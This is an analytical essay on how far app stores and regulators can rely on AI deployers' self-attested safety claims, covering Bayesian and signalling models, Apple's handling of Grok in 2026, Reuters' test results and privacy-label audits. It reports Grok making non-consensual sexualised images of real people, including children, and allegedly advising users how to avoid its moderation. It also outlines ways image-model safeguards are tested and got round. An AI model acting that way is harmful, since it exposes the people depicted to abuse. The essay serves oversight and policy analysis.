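# When a Deployer's Self-Attested Safety Claim Is Enough Evidence for a Gatekeeper

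## What a self-attested claim can show a gatekeeper

Most AI products need approval from a *gatekeeper*, such as an app store, cloud marketplace, government purchasing office or regulator, before they reach users. The *deployer* is whoever offers the product to users or buyers and is accountable for its safeguards. A *safeguard* is any measure meant to stop the product from causing a given harm. To find out whether a safeguard is in place, a gatekeeper often just asks the deployer. The deployer's answer is a *self-attestation*, its own statement, not checked by anyone else, that a safeguard or practice exists.

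Regulators of ordinary goods rely on something similar. *The Use of Supplier's Declaration of Conformity*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, describes a procedure in which a supplier gives written assurance that a product meets a standard or regulation. The supplier may base that assurance on test results or on its confidence in its own quality control.

Suppose a small company builds a photo-editing app on an image model rented from a larger supplier and submits the app to an app store. The store's form includes a question about whether the app blocks sexual edits of real people. The company ticks "yes", and the store lists the app. This example is invented, but according to investigations cited in *It Takes a Forum* (2026), more than 100 *nudification* apps, which undress people in photographs, have appeared in the Apple and Google stores. The store has to decide how much the company's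 answer should change its beliefs about the app, and whether that change is large enough to act on.

### Four claims in one answer

A deployer that says "We block sexual edits of real people" is claiming that the safeguard exists, that it is switched on in the product users download, that it works against people determined to get around it, and that it will stay in place after updates. Each later claim can be false even when the earlier ones are true, and the deployer knows less about each one than about the one before it.

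The deployer knows whether the safeguard exists, because it built the filter or rented it. The store can find out too, from a contract or a supplier's manual. But a deployer can truthfully say that a safeguard exists without having done anything to add one. For example, OpenAI builds safeguards against harmful images into the image model it rents to other companies. A written policy can be even weaker evidence. The terms of service of Civitai, a site where people share image models, are intended to prohibit sexual deepfakes, but *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) judged it likely that many of the models posted there can make them or are meant to.

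The deployer controls the settings that determine whether the safeguard is on. Black Forest Labs' *Edit or create an image with FLUX.1 Kontext [pro]*, the developer reference for an image-editing model, describes a moderation scale that the app's maker can set from 0 (strictest) to 6 (least strict), with a default of 2. OpenAI offers a choice between standard filtering and a less restrictive level called "low", and its developer reference keeps that choice for gpt-image-2, a model from 2026. A deployer could therefore ship the photo app with the filter turned most of the way down and still say that it has a filter. Some suppliers limit how far the filter can be turned down. Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies' software, documents the same 0-to-6 scale but caps it at 2 when a request starts from an existing image, which is the case that matters for undressing a real person.

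The deployer can look up its own setting, but the store usually can't, because the deployer's software sends the setting to the model supplier with each request and doesn't show it on the user's screen. A doubtful store could ask the supplier instead. Users of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf, have the same problem. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, worry that a developer may skip the advertised guardrail, misconfigure it or run an altered version. They consider it unrealistic to make developers open their agents to public audit, because the instructions inside are trade secrets, so they propose signed records of what ran instead.

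Proof that a filter ran would not show whether it works. Jin and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3, an openly available classifier for unsafe text, on a public collection of toxic and harmless chat messages. It caught 54% of the unsafe messages, and 59% of the messages it flagged were actually unsafe. A deployer running this classifier could honestly claim to have a guardrail switched on, even though nearly half of the unsafe messages in the test got through. These figures concern text and don't carry over to a photo filter, whose error rate could be much better or much worse. The photo app's maker knows its own filter's error rate only if it has had people try to get past the filter with misspellings, swimwear, medical pretexts and whatever else users will think of. Safeguards on image models can fall short in a similar way. The developer of Wan, an openly available model, says that it filtered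 sexual material out of the training data, yet *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that people can still adapt the model to produce such material fairly easily.

The store can test the company's claim without access to its code by uploading a photograph (of a consenting employee, say) and requesting a forbidden edit. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that tests of a system's visible behaviour are sufficient to show that a capability is present or to check a narrow, well-specified bound. They argue that such tests can't show that a model has no hidden objective, because a model that conceals one during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one. "Blocks sexual edits of real people" is narrow enough to test this way. One successful edit would refute a flat claim to block them, but fifty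 refusals would only make the claim more likely.

Seth and Sankarapu also distinguish between satisfying a rule and letting outsiders check a claim. A company may meet the letter of a statute by self-attestation without making the underlying claim any easier to verify. They call a safety claim *fragile* if independent parties can't reproduce the check, or if the evidence doesn't support the inference drawn from it. A fragile claim may well be true, but the store hasn't been given enough information to tell.

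Nobody can know that the safeguard will survive future updates. The deployer knows its intentions and may have a rule about rerunning the tests before each release, but it doesn't control every part of the product. Black Forest Labs now labels FLUX.1 Kontext [pro] a legacy model and points new customers to a successor, so an app built on the older model may well switch, and test results from the old model are weak evidence about the new one. The store can find out whether the safeguard still works only by checking again. Auditors handle this with what *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls a *validity period*, a stated time during which a finding counts as valid, provided it is revisited when the system changes. A ticked box on a submission form usually has no such period.

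### How much a "yes" should move belief

Suppose, with illustrative numbers throughout, that before reading any forms the store thinks 70% of the photo apps in its queue have a safeguard that works, meaning that all four claims are true. A store could reach about this figure even if it were fairly optimistic about each claim. If it gave the safeguard a 95% chance of existing, and each later claim a 90% chance given the ones before it, the result would be 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 0.69. Suppose also that 99% of deployers whose safeguard works tick "yes", and that 90% of the other deployers do too.

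*Bayes' rule*, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the store's new belief:

P(works | yes) = (0.70 × 0.99) / (0.70 × 0.99 + 0.30 × 0.90) = 0.693 / 0.963 ≈ 0.72

A "yes" raises the store's estimate that an app has a working safeguard only from 0.70 to 0.72. Of 1,000 submitted apps, 700 have a working safeguard, and 693 of those come with a "yes", as do 270 of the 300 without one. Of the 963 "yes" answers, 28% are therefore false, while 30% of all submissions lack a working safeguard. The form has screened out 30 apps without a working safeguard and 7 that have one.

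A "yes" multiplies the odds that the safeguard works by the ratio of the two "yes" rates, which is 0.99 divided by 0.90, or 1.1. This factor is the same for a trusted population and a dubious one, so a store that started at 0.30 would end at 0.32. Sounding more sincere or adding adjectives to the statement doesn't change the factor, so long as deployers with broken safeguards do the same. A "no" would be very informative, dropping the store's belief from 0.70 to about 0.19, but only 37 deployers in 1,000 give that answer.

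Now let the store attach a penalty that deployers believe in, such as removal of all their apps and forfeiture of their earnings if the statement turns out to be false. Say this cuts the false "yes" rate from 90% to 30% and leaves the honest deployers' rate at 99%. The factor rises from 1.1 to 3.3:

P(works | yes) = 0.693 / (0.693 + 0.30 × 0.30) = 0.693 / 0.783 ≈ 0.885

The same words on the form now carry more information because fewer deployers with a bad safeguard are willing to use them.

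Some deployers who give false answers are lying, and others never tested their filter. A penalty for *knowingly* false statements wouldn't change the second group's answers, and might even make them glad they hadn't tested. A penalty for any false statement would give them a reason to test, but it may also deter careful deployers from answering "yes", because they know how hard it is to vouch for any filter. If the careful deployers' "yes" rate fell from 99% to 80%, the store's belief after a "yes" would still reach 0.86, but the store would lose many more good apps.

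### Why the false "yes" is so common

The 90% figure was an assumption, but economists have good reasons to expect something like it when making a statement has no downside and brings a benefit. They call such statements *cheap talk*, meaning messages that affect people's payoffs only through what the listener does next.

In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) set up the standard model, in which a sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. They showed that in equilibrium (where neither side gains by changing its own behaviour) the sender divides the range of possible truths into intervals and honestly reveals only which interval contains the truth.

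*Cheap Talk*, a lecture by Wolitzky (2024), works through a simple version that shows how the coarseness depends on the conflict of interest. In the photo app example, *t* is the share of forbidden edits that the filter blocks, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. The store gives better-protected apps a wider audience, based on its best estimate of *t*. The deployer wants that estimate to be somewhat too high, at *t* + *b*, but no higher, because failures in front of a huge audience would hurt it. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the store's estimate and the estimate that side wants. If the deployer can send only two messages, "weak" and "strong", the boundary between them falls at ½ − 2*b*. When *b* is 0.1, the boundary is 0.3, and the store reads "weak" as 0.15 and "strong" as 0.65, the midpoints of the two intervals. A deployer whose filter blocks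 exactly 30% wants the store to believe 40%, which is 0.25 from either reading, so it gains nothing by switching messages. Deployers below the boundary prefer to say "weak", because "strong" would push the store's estimate too far above the one they want. Once *b* reaches 0.25, the boundary falls to zero, and from that point the store can learn nothing from the deployer's message.

A yes-or-no decision on admission lacks that brake, because the photo app's maker wants its app in the store whether the filter blocks everything or nothing. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996), a survey for non-specialists, gives a similar example, in which a job applicant knows her own ability and the employer doesn't. If a person of low ability would be miserable in the demanding job, she will say so, and the employer can believe her. If the demanding job pays better and nobody monitors performance closely,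 she will want it and claim high ability whatever her ability is, so her claim is worthless. The difference is whether the speaker would want the listener to be mistaken. A developer who tells the store which phones an app runs on is like the applicant in the first case, because a wrong answer leads to crashes and refunds. A developer who vouches for a safeguard that protects strangers in other people's photographs is much closer to the applicant in the second.

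Under a strict reading of the theory, the store's belief stays at its starting value of 0.70. The extra 0.02 in the Bayes example comes from assuming that one in ten deployers with a failing safeguard admits it. That assumption isn't far-fetched, since Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less than game theory implies they should. But a gatekeeper that relies on it is trusting the honesty of the companies it has most reason to worry about.

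Penalties discourage false claims by leaving senders worse off when they lie. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a cost of lying to Crawford and Sobel's model. This cost could represent the risk of an audit and a fine, the effort of faking evidence, or a dislike of lying. As the cost grows very large, statements approach the truth. As it shrinks towards zero, many different senders make the same inflated claims. In between, almost everyone exaggerates and the receiver discounts the claims. Kartik also found that, however high the cost, some senders still bunch at the strongest claims. This is one reason the example has the false "yes" rate fall to 30% rather than zero.

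The deployer can also voluntarily do something costly. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) shows that such an action can inform an employer if it costs less productive workers more. In its example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2, and a given amount of education costs the less productive group twice as much. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a set amount of education and 1 to everyone else. If that amount costs the less productive workers between 1 and 2, only the more productive ones will get it, so employers can tell the two groups apart even if the education teaches the workers nothing. If education cost both groups the same, they would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it.

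Ticking a box fails Spence's condition because it is equally easy for every deployer. A forfeitable bond could meet it. Suppose admission is worth $3,000 to the photo app's maker, and the store demands a $10,000 bond that is lost if anybody produces a forbidden edit within a year. With a good filter, the chance of losing the bond might be 5%, an expected cost of $500. With a poor one, it might be 80%, or $8,000, so only a company with a good filter would post the bond. An expensive gesture, such as a glossy safety page, also fails the condition if it costs good and bad deployers the same.

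Spence was writing about people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for accurate reporting. The maker of a single photo app fits that description. A large vendor that submits products every month has more to lose from a false statement, so its "yes" may deserve more weight, provided somebody would eventually notice the falsehood.

### Refuse, admit or check

Belief alone doesn't settle what the store should do. It has three options, and their value depends on what is at stake. Let *q* be the store's belief that the safeguard works, *B* the value of admitting a good app and *L* the loss from admitting a bad one. A check catches a share *d* of the bad apps, wrongly rejects a share *f* of the good ones, and costs *c*. The expected values are then:

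- refuse: 0
- admit on the deployer's word: *qB* − (1 − *q*)*L*
- check first: *q*(1 − *f*)*B* − (1 − *q*)(1 − *d*)*L* − *c*

The table uses *B* = $5,000, *d* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.05, which are again only illustrative. It shows the results for a small loss and a large loss given the store's belief after an ordinary "yes", and for the large loss given its belief after a "yes" backed by a credible penalty.

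| Belief *q* | Loss *L* | Refuse | Admit on word | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | $500 | $0 | $3,460 | $3,406 − *c* |
| 0.72 | $50,000 | $0 | −$10,400 | $2,020 − *c* |
| 0.885 | $50,000 | $0 | −$1,325 | $3,629 − *c* |

When a bad app does $500 of damage, the deployer's word is enough, even if checking it is free. Checking saves 0.28 × 0.9 × $500, or $126 per submission, by catching bad apps, but loses 0.72 × 0.05 × $5,000, or $180, by wrongly rejecting good ones. The deployer's claim itself adds little here, because the store would do nearly as well by admitting every app without asking for one.

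When the loss is $50,000, the same "yes" is far from enough. Admitting on the deployer's word loses $10,400 on average, so refusing is better, and checking is better still if it costs less than $2,020 per app. Admitting on the deployer's word beats refusing only when *q* exceeds *L*/(*B* + *L*), which is about 0.09 for the small loss and 0.91 for the large one. The credible penalty raises *q* to 0.885, which is still slightly too low for the large loss.

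Between those cases, with belief at 0.72, a free check becomes better than relying on the deployer's word once the loss exceeds about $714. A check costing $500 becomes better at about $2,700. Above roughly $12,900, admitting on the deployer's word is worse than refusing outright. These thresholds are illustrative, but the pattern matches how standards bodies reason about products such as toasters and toys. According to the *U.S. Conformity Assessment System*, an official overview of American practice, the risk from non-compliance determines how rigorous and independent an assessment should be, and a more elaborate assessment than necessary adds cost and delay.

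The size of *L* depends on whose losses the store counts. A store that counts only refunds and bad press might in good faith estimate $500. A woman whose classmate used an app to make a fake nude from her photograph would put the loss higher. If the store leaves her loss out, it can apply the rule correctly and still admit an app it should have checked, and more careful arithmetic won't reveal the mistake.

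The rule as written treats checking as all or nothing for a given kind of app. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, studied when to check more selectively. One party in his model knows the outcome of a project, and the other can learn it only through an audit that someone has to pay for. Townsend found that the best arrangement leaves a whole range of outcomes unaudited. A firm is inspected only if it says it can't pay its bondholders in full, and an insurer investigates only people who file claims. Both check the reports that the speaker could gain by faking. For the photo store, those are the "yes" answers, since a company has little reason to lie about having no safeguard.

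Townsend also showed that random audits can do better than guaranteed ones. If the speaker would lose enough if caught, an audit with some probability below one keeps the speaker honest and saves the cost of the audits that don't take place. Townsend's auditors never make mistakes, but the store's check misses one bad app in ten, so the store needs a larger penalty or more frequent audits. The later discussion of cheap checks covers how often to audit and how many tests to use. The store also has to carry out the audits. If deployers learn that it never does, the false "yes" rate is likely to drift back towards 90%, and the store's belief towards 0.72.

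## Apple and xAI's promised fixes to Grok

In January 2026 Apple had to judge promises from xAI, a deployer with far more power to argue with a store than the maker of a single photo app. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, made the chatbot Grok and owned the social network X. (SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February and renamed its AI division SpaceX Super Intelligence in October.) Apple's App Store carried separate apps for X and Grok. People could address Grok's account on X, which replied in public posts, or use Grok privately through its own app and website.

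### The images and the assurances

In late December 2025, X users began asking the Grok account to undress women and children in real photographs. Requests surged on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, counted more than 4.4 million images from the account in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine, and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, used a wider definition that included men, children and swimwear, and estimated about three million. It also estimated that 23,000 of the images sexualised children, scaling up from 101 found in a random sample of 20,000. The totals are uncertain, but even the lowest is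 too high for a working safeguard to have been in place.

xAI did have a policy. According to Bloomberg Government's *Grok Sexual Images Draw Rebuke, France Flags Content as Illegal* (2026), the images of minors appeared to break Grok's own acceptable use policy, which prohibits sexualising children. X's assurance of 4 January, quoted in California Insider's *Tennessee Minors Sue Musk’s xAI, Alleging Grok Generated Sexually Explicit Images*, was about users rather than the chatbot. X's Safety account wrote that the company removes illegal content and suspends accounts, and that anyone who got Grok to make such content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. On 8 January X limited image-making to paying subscribers, which greatly reduced the number of images but didn't rule out any kind of edit. Musk said he was aware of "literally zero" child abuse images made with Grok,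 according to CyberScoop's *Former sexual abuse victims say Grok used their images*. Anyone who hadn't looked could truthfully say the same.

On 14 January, X announced technical measures to stop the @Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing, according to Silverman's *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (2026). Around the same time, xAI said it had blocked users from generating images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal" (Claims Journal, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX*, 2026). X's announcement covered one account, and xAI didn't name the places where its block applied.

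Three US senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, had by then asked Apple and Google to remove both apps until Musk dealt with the problem. In their letter, summarised by Wyden's office in *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, they pointed out that both stores already prohibited such material. They also wrote that doing nothing about Grok would undermine the companies' argument, made in public and in court, that their stores are safer than letting people download apps directly.

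### What Apple did and what it knew

Apple made no public comment. It replied to the senators in a private letter on 30 January, which NBC News obtained in April. 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store* relays NBC's account and quotes the letter. After receiving complaints and seeing the news coverage, Apple found X and Grok in breach of its guidelines and told the developers to produce a plan for better content moderation. xAI submitted an update to Grok, which Apple rejected because the changes "didn't go far enough". The developers then submitted revised versions of both apps. Apple decided that X had "substantially resolved its violations" but that Grok was still in breach, so it rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. After more changes, Apple concluded that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

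Apple had little need to test Grok at first, because Grok was posting the images publicly on X, where a reviewer could see them. The moderation plan was no better evidence than any other written policy, but Apple didn't accept it as sufficient. It reviewed what xAI submitted next and rejected Grok twice. It also judged the X and Grok apps separately and reached different decisions on them.

Apple's method for reaching those answers is unknown. Its reviewers may have typed a hundred requests into each version, or they may have read xAI's description of the changes and tried a handful. The published extracts of the letter include no test method, number of attempts or pass mark, and no sign that anybody checked Grok again after approving it. The guidelines don't supply these details either. The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store* quotes their ban on "offensive,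 insensitive, upsetting" content. A reviewer can recognise a flagrant breach from that wording, but can't tell whether a chatbot that refuses nine in ten forbidden edits should pass.

Apple wrote that X had substantially *resolved* its violations and that Grok had substantially *improved*. An app that went from making a forbidden image in 80% of attempts to 40% would have improved substantially but would still be in breach. Apple may have meant the same thing by both phrases, but an outsider can't tell.

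App review also has a built-in weakness when the product is a chatbot. Grok generates images on xAI's servers, so xAI can loosen or tighten the filter without sending Apple a new version, and Apple's approval can become outdated. Apple's findings may also never have been true for every user. xAI restricted some features by subscription and some by country, so a reviewer with a free account in California might see Grok refuse different requests than a paying user in Manila would.

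### What reporters found when they tried it

Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the US and the UK, ran the kind of test that Apple could have run. Reuters published the results on 3 February as *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, and The Independent published a fuller text as *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. The reporters uploaded fully clothed photographs of themselves and each other, asked Grok to put the person in sexually provocative or humiliating poses, and told it in invented scenarios that the person hadn't consented. An attempt counted against Grok if it produced the sexualised image. The reporters didn't ask for full nudity or explicit sex acts, so the results don't show how Grok would have handled such requests.

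| Round | Attempts | Sexualised images produced | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–16 January | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27–28 January | 43 | 29 | 67% |

In 31 of the 45 first-round failures, the reporters had also warned Grok that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had told it that the images would be used to degrade the person. Reuters couldn't establish whether the lower second-round figure reflected a change to the model, a change in policy or randomness. If nothing had changed between rounds and the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that wide about one time in ten.

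Even the 24 attempts that produced no sexualised image of the person are poor evidence of a safeguard. Grok replied that the request was inappropriate in only seven of them. In others, it didn't respond, gave a generic error message or drew a different, apparently invented person. An app store that counted all 24 as refusals would have overestimated how well the filter worked.

The reporters also gave the same or nearly the same requests to OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama, and all three declined every time. This comparison is the most useful part of the test for a gatekeeper, because xAI couldn't plausibly argue that blocking such edits was beyond the technology of early 2026, and Apple could have required Grok to match its rivals instead of inventing its own standard. xAI repeatedly answered questions about the findings with "Legacy Media Lies".

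Reuters' second round of tests ended two days before Apple told the senators that it had approved Grok. The published extracts don't include the approval date. If Apple approved Grok before 27 January, it approved a chatbot that was failing about two tries in three. If the approval came in the last days of the month, xAI may have made further changes that Reuters didn't test.

NBC News looked again in April and documented dozens of sexualised images of real people that had appeared publicly on X over the previous month. It reported that some users were still getting around the restrictions. But the volume was far below January's, and according to iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff*, Grok no longer seemed to comply with explicit requests to undress people, and NBC's recent examples included no obvious photographs of children. NBC collected images that users had posted, whereas Reuters made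 a fixed number of attempts, so their results can't be combined to show a trend in Grok's failure rate.

X answered NBC with a list of safeguards, which MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* reprints. The list included prompt filters, frequent model updates and "continuous monitoring of public usage". A chatbot could have all of these safeguards and still fail most of the time, and monitoring public usage would miss what people do in private. By November the company was more specific, telling Silverman that classifiers screen every prompt and check every output, and that its protections "are designed to refuse" requests for explicit images of minors or real people. It still described only what it had built and intended, and gave no figure for how often the protections work. The promise also covers only *explicit* images, which leaves out most of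 what Reuters asked for.

### Why fixing the public posts didn't fix the chatbot

X's promise of 14 January was roughly true of the account it named. Conger and colleagues found that the account afterwards ignored most requests for images of people in bikinis, though it still produced images of them in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. They also found that the restrictions didn't extend to Grok's app or website, where users could still generate sexual content in private. The same company ran the account, the app and the website, and could restrict one without restricting the others.

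Evidence about Grok's public posts also doesn't show whether the private chatbot has been fixed. Researchers could measure the public problem by collecting posts, and anyone could see when the flood of images stopped, but nobody outside the company can count private images. Outsiders can learn about the private chatbot only by sending it requests, as Reuters did. A deployer under pressure therefore gains most by fixing what people can see, whether or not it means to deceive anyone.

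Ofcom, the British online safety regulator, called X's announcement a welcome development, and the Philippines and Malaysia responded to the visible fix by lifting their blocks on Grok. But in the first days after the announcement, the chatbot did what Reuters reporters asked in four out of five attempts.

Ofcom could investigate X but not the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. As Ofcom (2026) explained in February, Britain's Online Safety Act covers content that users share with each other, and images that a chatbot makes in a one-to-one conversation mostly fall outside it unless they are pornographic. Apple had power over both apps because both needed its approval, so its unpublished test of the Grok app matters more than its verdict on X.

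### The regulators at the end of 2026

None of the main proceedings has produced a ruling on whether the safeguards were adequate. Ofcom opened its case on 12 January. By October, according to Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), it had narrowed the case to illegal content and had not issued a provisional finding. But it had used its legal powers to obtain information from X, and discovered that users who hadn't proved their age could reach some of the pornography behind X's age gates. X fixed the flaw at once. It was unrelated to the reports about Grok that prompted the case, and Ofcom found it only because it examined X's measures for itself.

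The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January and had not reached a decision by early December. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, very large platforms must assess and report their own risks. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) points out that X has published three annual reports and none of them assessed Grok. One report classed the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. If the Commission disagrees, a platform will be able to file a self-assessment that counts as complete even though it omits the platform's riskiest feature.

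In the United States, 35 state attorneys general wrote to xAI, and California ordered it to stop generating explicit images without consent. Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue, on 23 November. Both are suing under consumer protection law, so the company's assurances are part of the alleged wrong. In *Attorneys General Jones and Rayfield File Suit Against SpaceX*, the Office of the Attorney General of Virginia accuses the company of "false reassurances". The state's investigators say that Grok's moderation was inconsistent and that the chatbot advised users how to avoid triggering it. These are allegations, and the company blames users who worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". If the states win, they will have penalized xAI for a false safety claim, which no app store has yet done.

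### Private pressure or removal

One argument for Apple's approach is that a developer has less reason to listen to a store that has already removed its app. Grok's website would have stayed open whatever Apple did. Removal would also have affected many people who never made such an image. Grok's AI features had about 117 million monthly users by the end of March, according to company filings that Oregon cites. xAI came back with further changes after each rejection, so it seems to have taken the threat of removal seriously.

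It is harder to say how much of the improvement Apple caused. MacRumors calls Apple the instigator of the changes, but Ofcom had contacted X by 5 January, and legislators, state prosecutors and several governments were applying pressure at the same time. iDrop News attributes the fall in volume mainly to the novelty wearing off.

Critics first object that Apple applied a double standard. Without a court order, it had removed ICEBlock, an app for reporting sightings of US immigration agents, on the grounds that the app could harm a targeted group. Grok was doing visible harm on a far larger scale, but Apple gave it only a private warning. Keeping the warning secret made this worse, because people deciding whether to install Grok didn't know that Apple had found it in breach, and other developers couldn't learn from the case what Apple would tolerate. Sherman (2026), a campaigner who wants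 state attorneys general to act against the app stores, argues in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps* that Grok's continued presence in the stores in December is a reason to stop relying on their judgement.

The critics' strongest argument is procedural. When a store rejects an update, the version already on sale stays on sale. Apple's two rejections therefore didn't stop anyone from downloading an app that Apple itself had found in breach, and the people in the photographs suffered the harm while the two companies negotiated. Instead of removing Grok altogether, Apple could have told xAI to switch off edits to photographs of people until a version passed, and left the rest of the app alone. xAI could hardly have called this impractical, since X had already stopped non-paying users from making images on 8 January.

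## Self-declared labels and undressing apps in the Apple and Google stores

Apple gave Grok individual attention after senators, governments and newspapers complained about it. Few of the roughly 1.8 million other apps in its store will attract that much notice, and much of what Apple and Google know about such apps comes from forms their developers fill in.

### What developers declare and what the stores review

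Developers supply most of an app's listing in either store, although it looks like the store's own description. Apple's *App Store* (2025), a risk assessment published under EU law, lists the age rating, privacy policy link and description of data handling among the details developers enter. Apple calculates the age rating from the developer's answers to a questionnaire. It has added questions on subjects such as violence and medicine, and it tells developers to consider how chatbots and AI assistants affect the amount of sensitive content in their apps. Developers also fill in the *privacy label*, a standard summary of which kinds of data an app collects and why.

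Google's version of the label is the Data safety section. Every developer with a published app must complete the form, even if the app collects nothing. Google looks at the answers during app review, but tells developers that this review is "not designed to verify the accuracy and completeness" of what they declare. A developer can also pay an authorised laboratory for a security review and display a badge next to the declarations. Google warns developers that the laboratory may not check whether the declarations are true, though a user who sees the badge could easily assume that it did. Google also tells developers that they "must self-certify" that their app obeys the relevant child safety laws and that they act on child abuse material once they know about it.

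Both stores do review the apps themselves. Apple says automated systems and trained people examine every app and every update before publication. But it also says it "cannot monitor" defamatory or offensive content inside apps and relies on developers to give users a way to report it. That gap is bigger for an image generator than for a calculator, because the generator makes its pictures after the review.

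Google's separate policy for such apps, *AI-Generated Content*, requires them to prevent the generation of restricted content and to let users report offensive output without leaving the app. Google's explanation of the policy gives non-consensual sexual deepfakes as an example of a violation. The policy lets developers choose how to prevent restricted content, and Google's *Best Practices to Safeguard AI-Generated Content* only suggests filters and classifiers. A reviewer can quickly find the report button but has to test the app to learn whether it prevents restricted content.

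### Privacy labels compared with what apps send

Privacy labels are a good test of how far a store can trust self-attestation, because researchers can record the data that leaves a device and compare it with the label. Three such studies reported headline error rates of 58%, 7.7% and 81%. Much of the difference comes from what each counted as an error.

The newest study, *AVP-Inspect* (Xiong, Simhadri and colleagues, 2026), covers apps for the Vision Pro, Apple's headset. Apple gives outsiders no way to operate the headset with software, so the researchers used a small Bluetooth device that imitates a mouse and keyboard. They ran 324 apps for 20 minutes each and compared the data sent with the app's privacy policy, its label and its *privacy manifest*, a machine-readable declaration packaged with the app. For 188 apps, or 58%, at least one of the three was wrong or incomplete. Fewer apps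 had false labels: 64, about a fifth of the sample, sent a kind of data that their labels said they didn't collect. Apple reproduced the findings when the researchers reported them, so it can evidently run such a check.

*Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested 2,441 labelled apps from the Spanish Google Play store. Each app was left idle for two minutes, then tapped at random by software for three more, and 188 apps (7.7%) sent data missing from their labels. This is a minimum, because such a short test misses much of what an app does and the comparison covered only a few kinds of data. Among apps with a usable privacy policy, 22.5% sent data missing from the policy. This rate is higher mostly because that comparison also counted technical details such as the phone's model.

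The older figure of 81% comes from *Abandon All Hope Ye Who Enter Here* (Arkalakis, Diamantaris and colleagues, 2024), which tested almost 5,000 free Android apps in 2022 and 2023, soon after Google had made its form mandatory. The study counted data as "collected" whenever an app called a function that reads it from the phone, but Google asks developers to declare only data that leaves the phone. An app that used someone's location without sending it anywhere could therefore count as an error without breaking Google's rule. The study also examined network traffic to see what apps shared, and found undeclared sharing in 44% of them. That figure isn't comparable with the 7.7% either, because the two studies used different apps and looked for different data, so the drop doesn't show progress.

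Many of the errors are probably unintentional. Developers build apps partly from *software development kits*, ready-made code from other companies that handles tasks such as advertising, payments and usage statistics. Xiong and colleagues traced most of the undisclosed traffic to this code. They wrote to 119 developers and ten replied, four of whom relied on the kit makers' own descriptions of what the code does. In such cases the store publishes a claim that the developer took from a supplier, and neither has checked what the code sends. Five developers argued that their labels already covered the data in question, and Apple's categories are loose enough that some of these disputes are understandable.

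Both stores now do more than collect the forms. Since May 2024, Apple has required new submissions to include privacy manifests, which developers still write themselves, partly so that software can check them. Only 84 of the 324 headset apps had one, although some of the others may predate the rule. For 23 of those 84, the developer declared no tracking, but the app sent data to known tracking services. Google catches some false forms. In *Issue found*, a thread on a programming forum, a developer quotes a notice from Google, which had detected user data leaving the phone that the form didn't mention.

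### Searching for undressing apps

Unlike a false privacy label, which mainly harms the person who installed the app, an undressing app harms someone else, who has probably never seen the listing. In January 2026, during the Grok scandal, the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" for *Broken Promises*. It tested dozens of the top results, then dozens more apps from a list shared by the broadcaster CNBC.

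The testers used AI-generated pictures of women who don't exist. They uploaded a picture of a clothed woman to image and video generators and asked the apps to undress her. In face-swap apps, they tried to put her face on a nude body. They used only free features. Where an app had none, they sometimes relied on the templates advertised on its home screen.

They found 55 apps on Google Play and 47 in the App Store that could show a woman naked, partly naked or in minimal clothing such as a bikini. Thirty-eight apps were in both stores, so the often-quoted total of more than 100 covers 64 different apps.

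Several developers had rules or filters that would have seemed adequate on a self-declaration form. DreamFace's terms of service banned sexually explicit content, but the app made a topless video of the test figure. AI Dress Up detected that an image it had made was nude, blurred it and displayed an adult-content warning, but then let the user tap to see it. Its developer could have truthfully told Google that the app detects nudity. WonderSnap's iPhone version refused to remove a woman's top, but its Android version complied, so a good result in one store wouldn't have shown that the other store's version was safe.

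The age ratings were no more reliable. Developers supply the information behind both stores' ratings, yet the stores rated these apps differently. DreamFace was rated 13+ on Google Play and 9+ in the App Store. RemakeFace, which put the test figure's face on a topless body, was rated for all ages on Google Play and 17+ in the App Store.

Both stores removed apps quickly once they had the list. Apple told CNBC that it had removed 28 of the apps (the researchers counted 27) and had warned other developers that their apps could be removed too. Google first suspended several apps and within hours had removed 31. Apple later restored two after their developers fixed the problems, according to ForkLog, a news site citing CNBC. Some other developers raised their apps' age ratings, which may keep children from using the apps but doesn't protect the women whose photos are uploaded to them.

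### Search results and advertising in April

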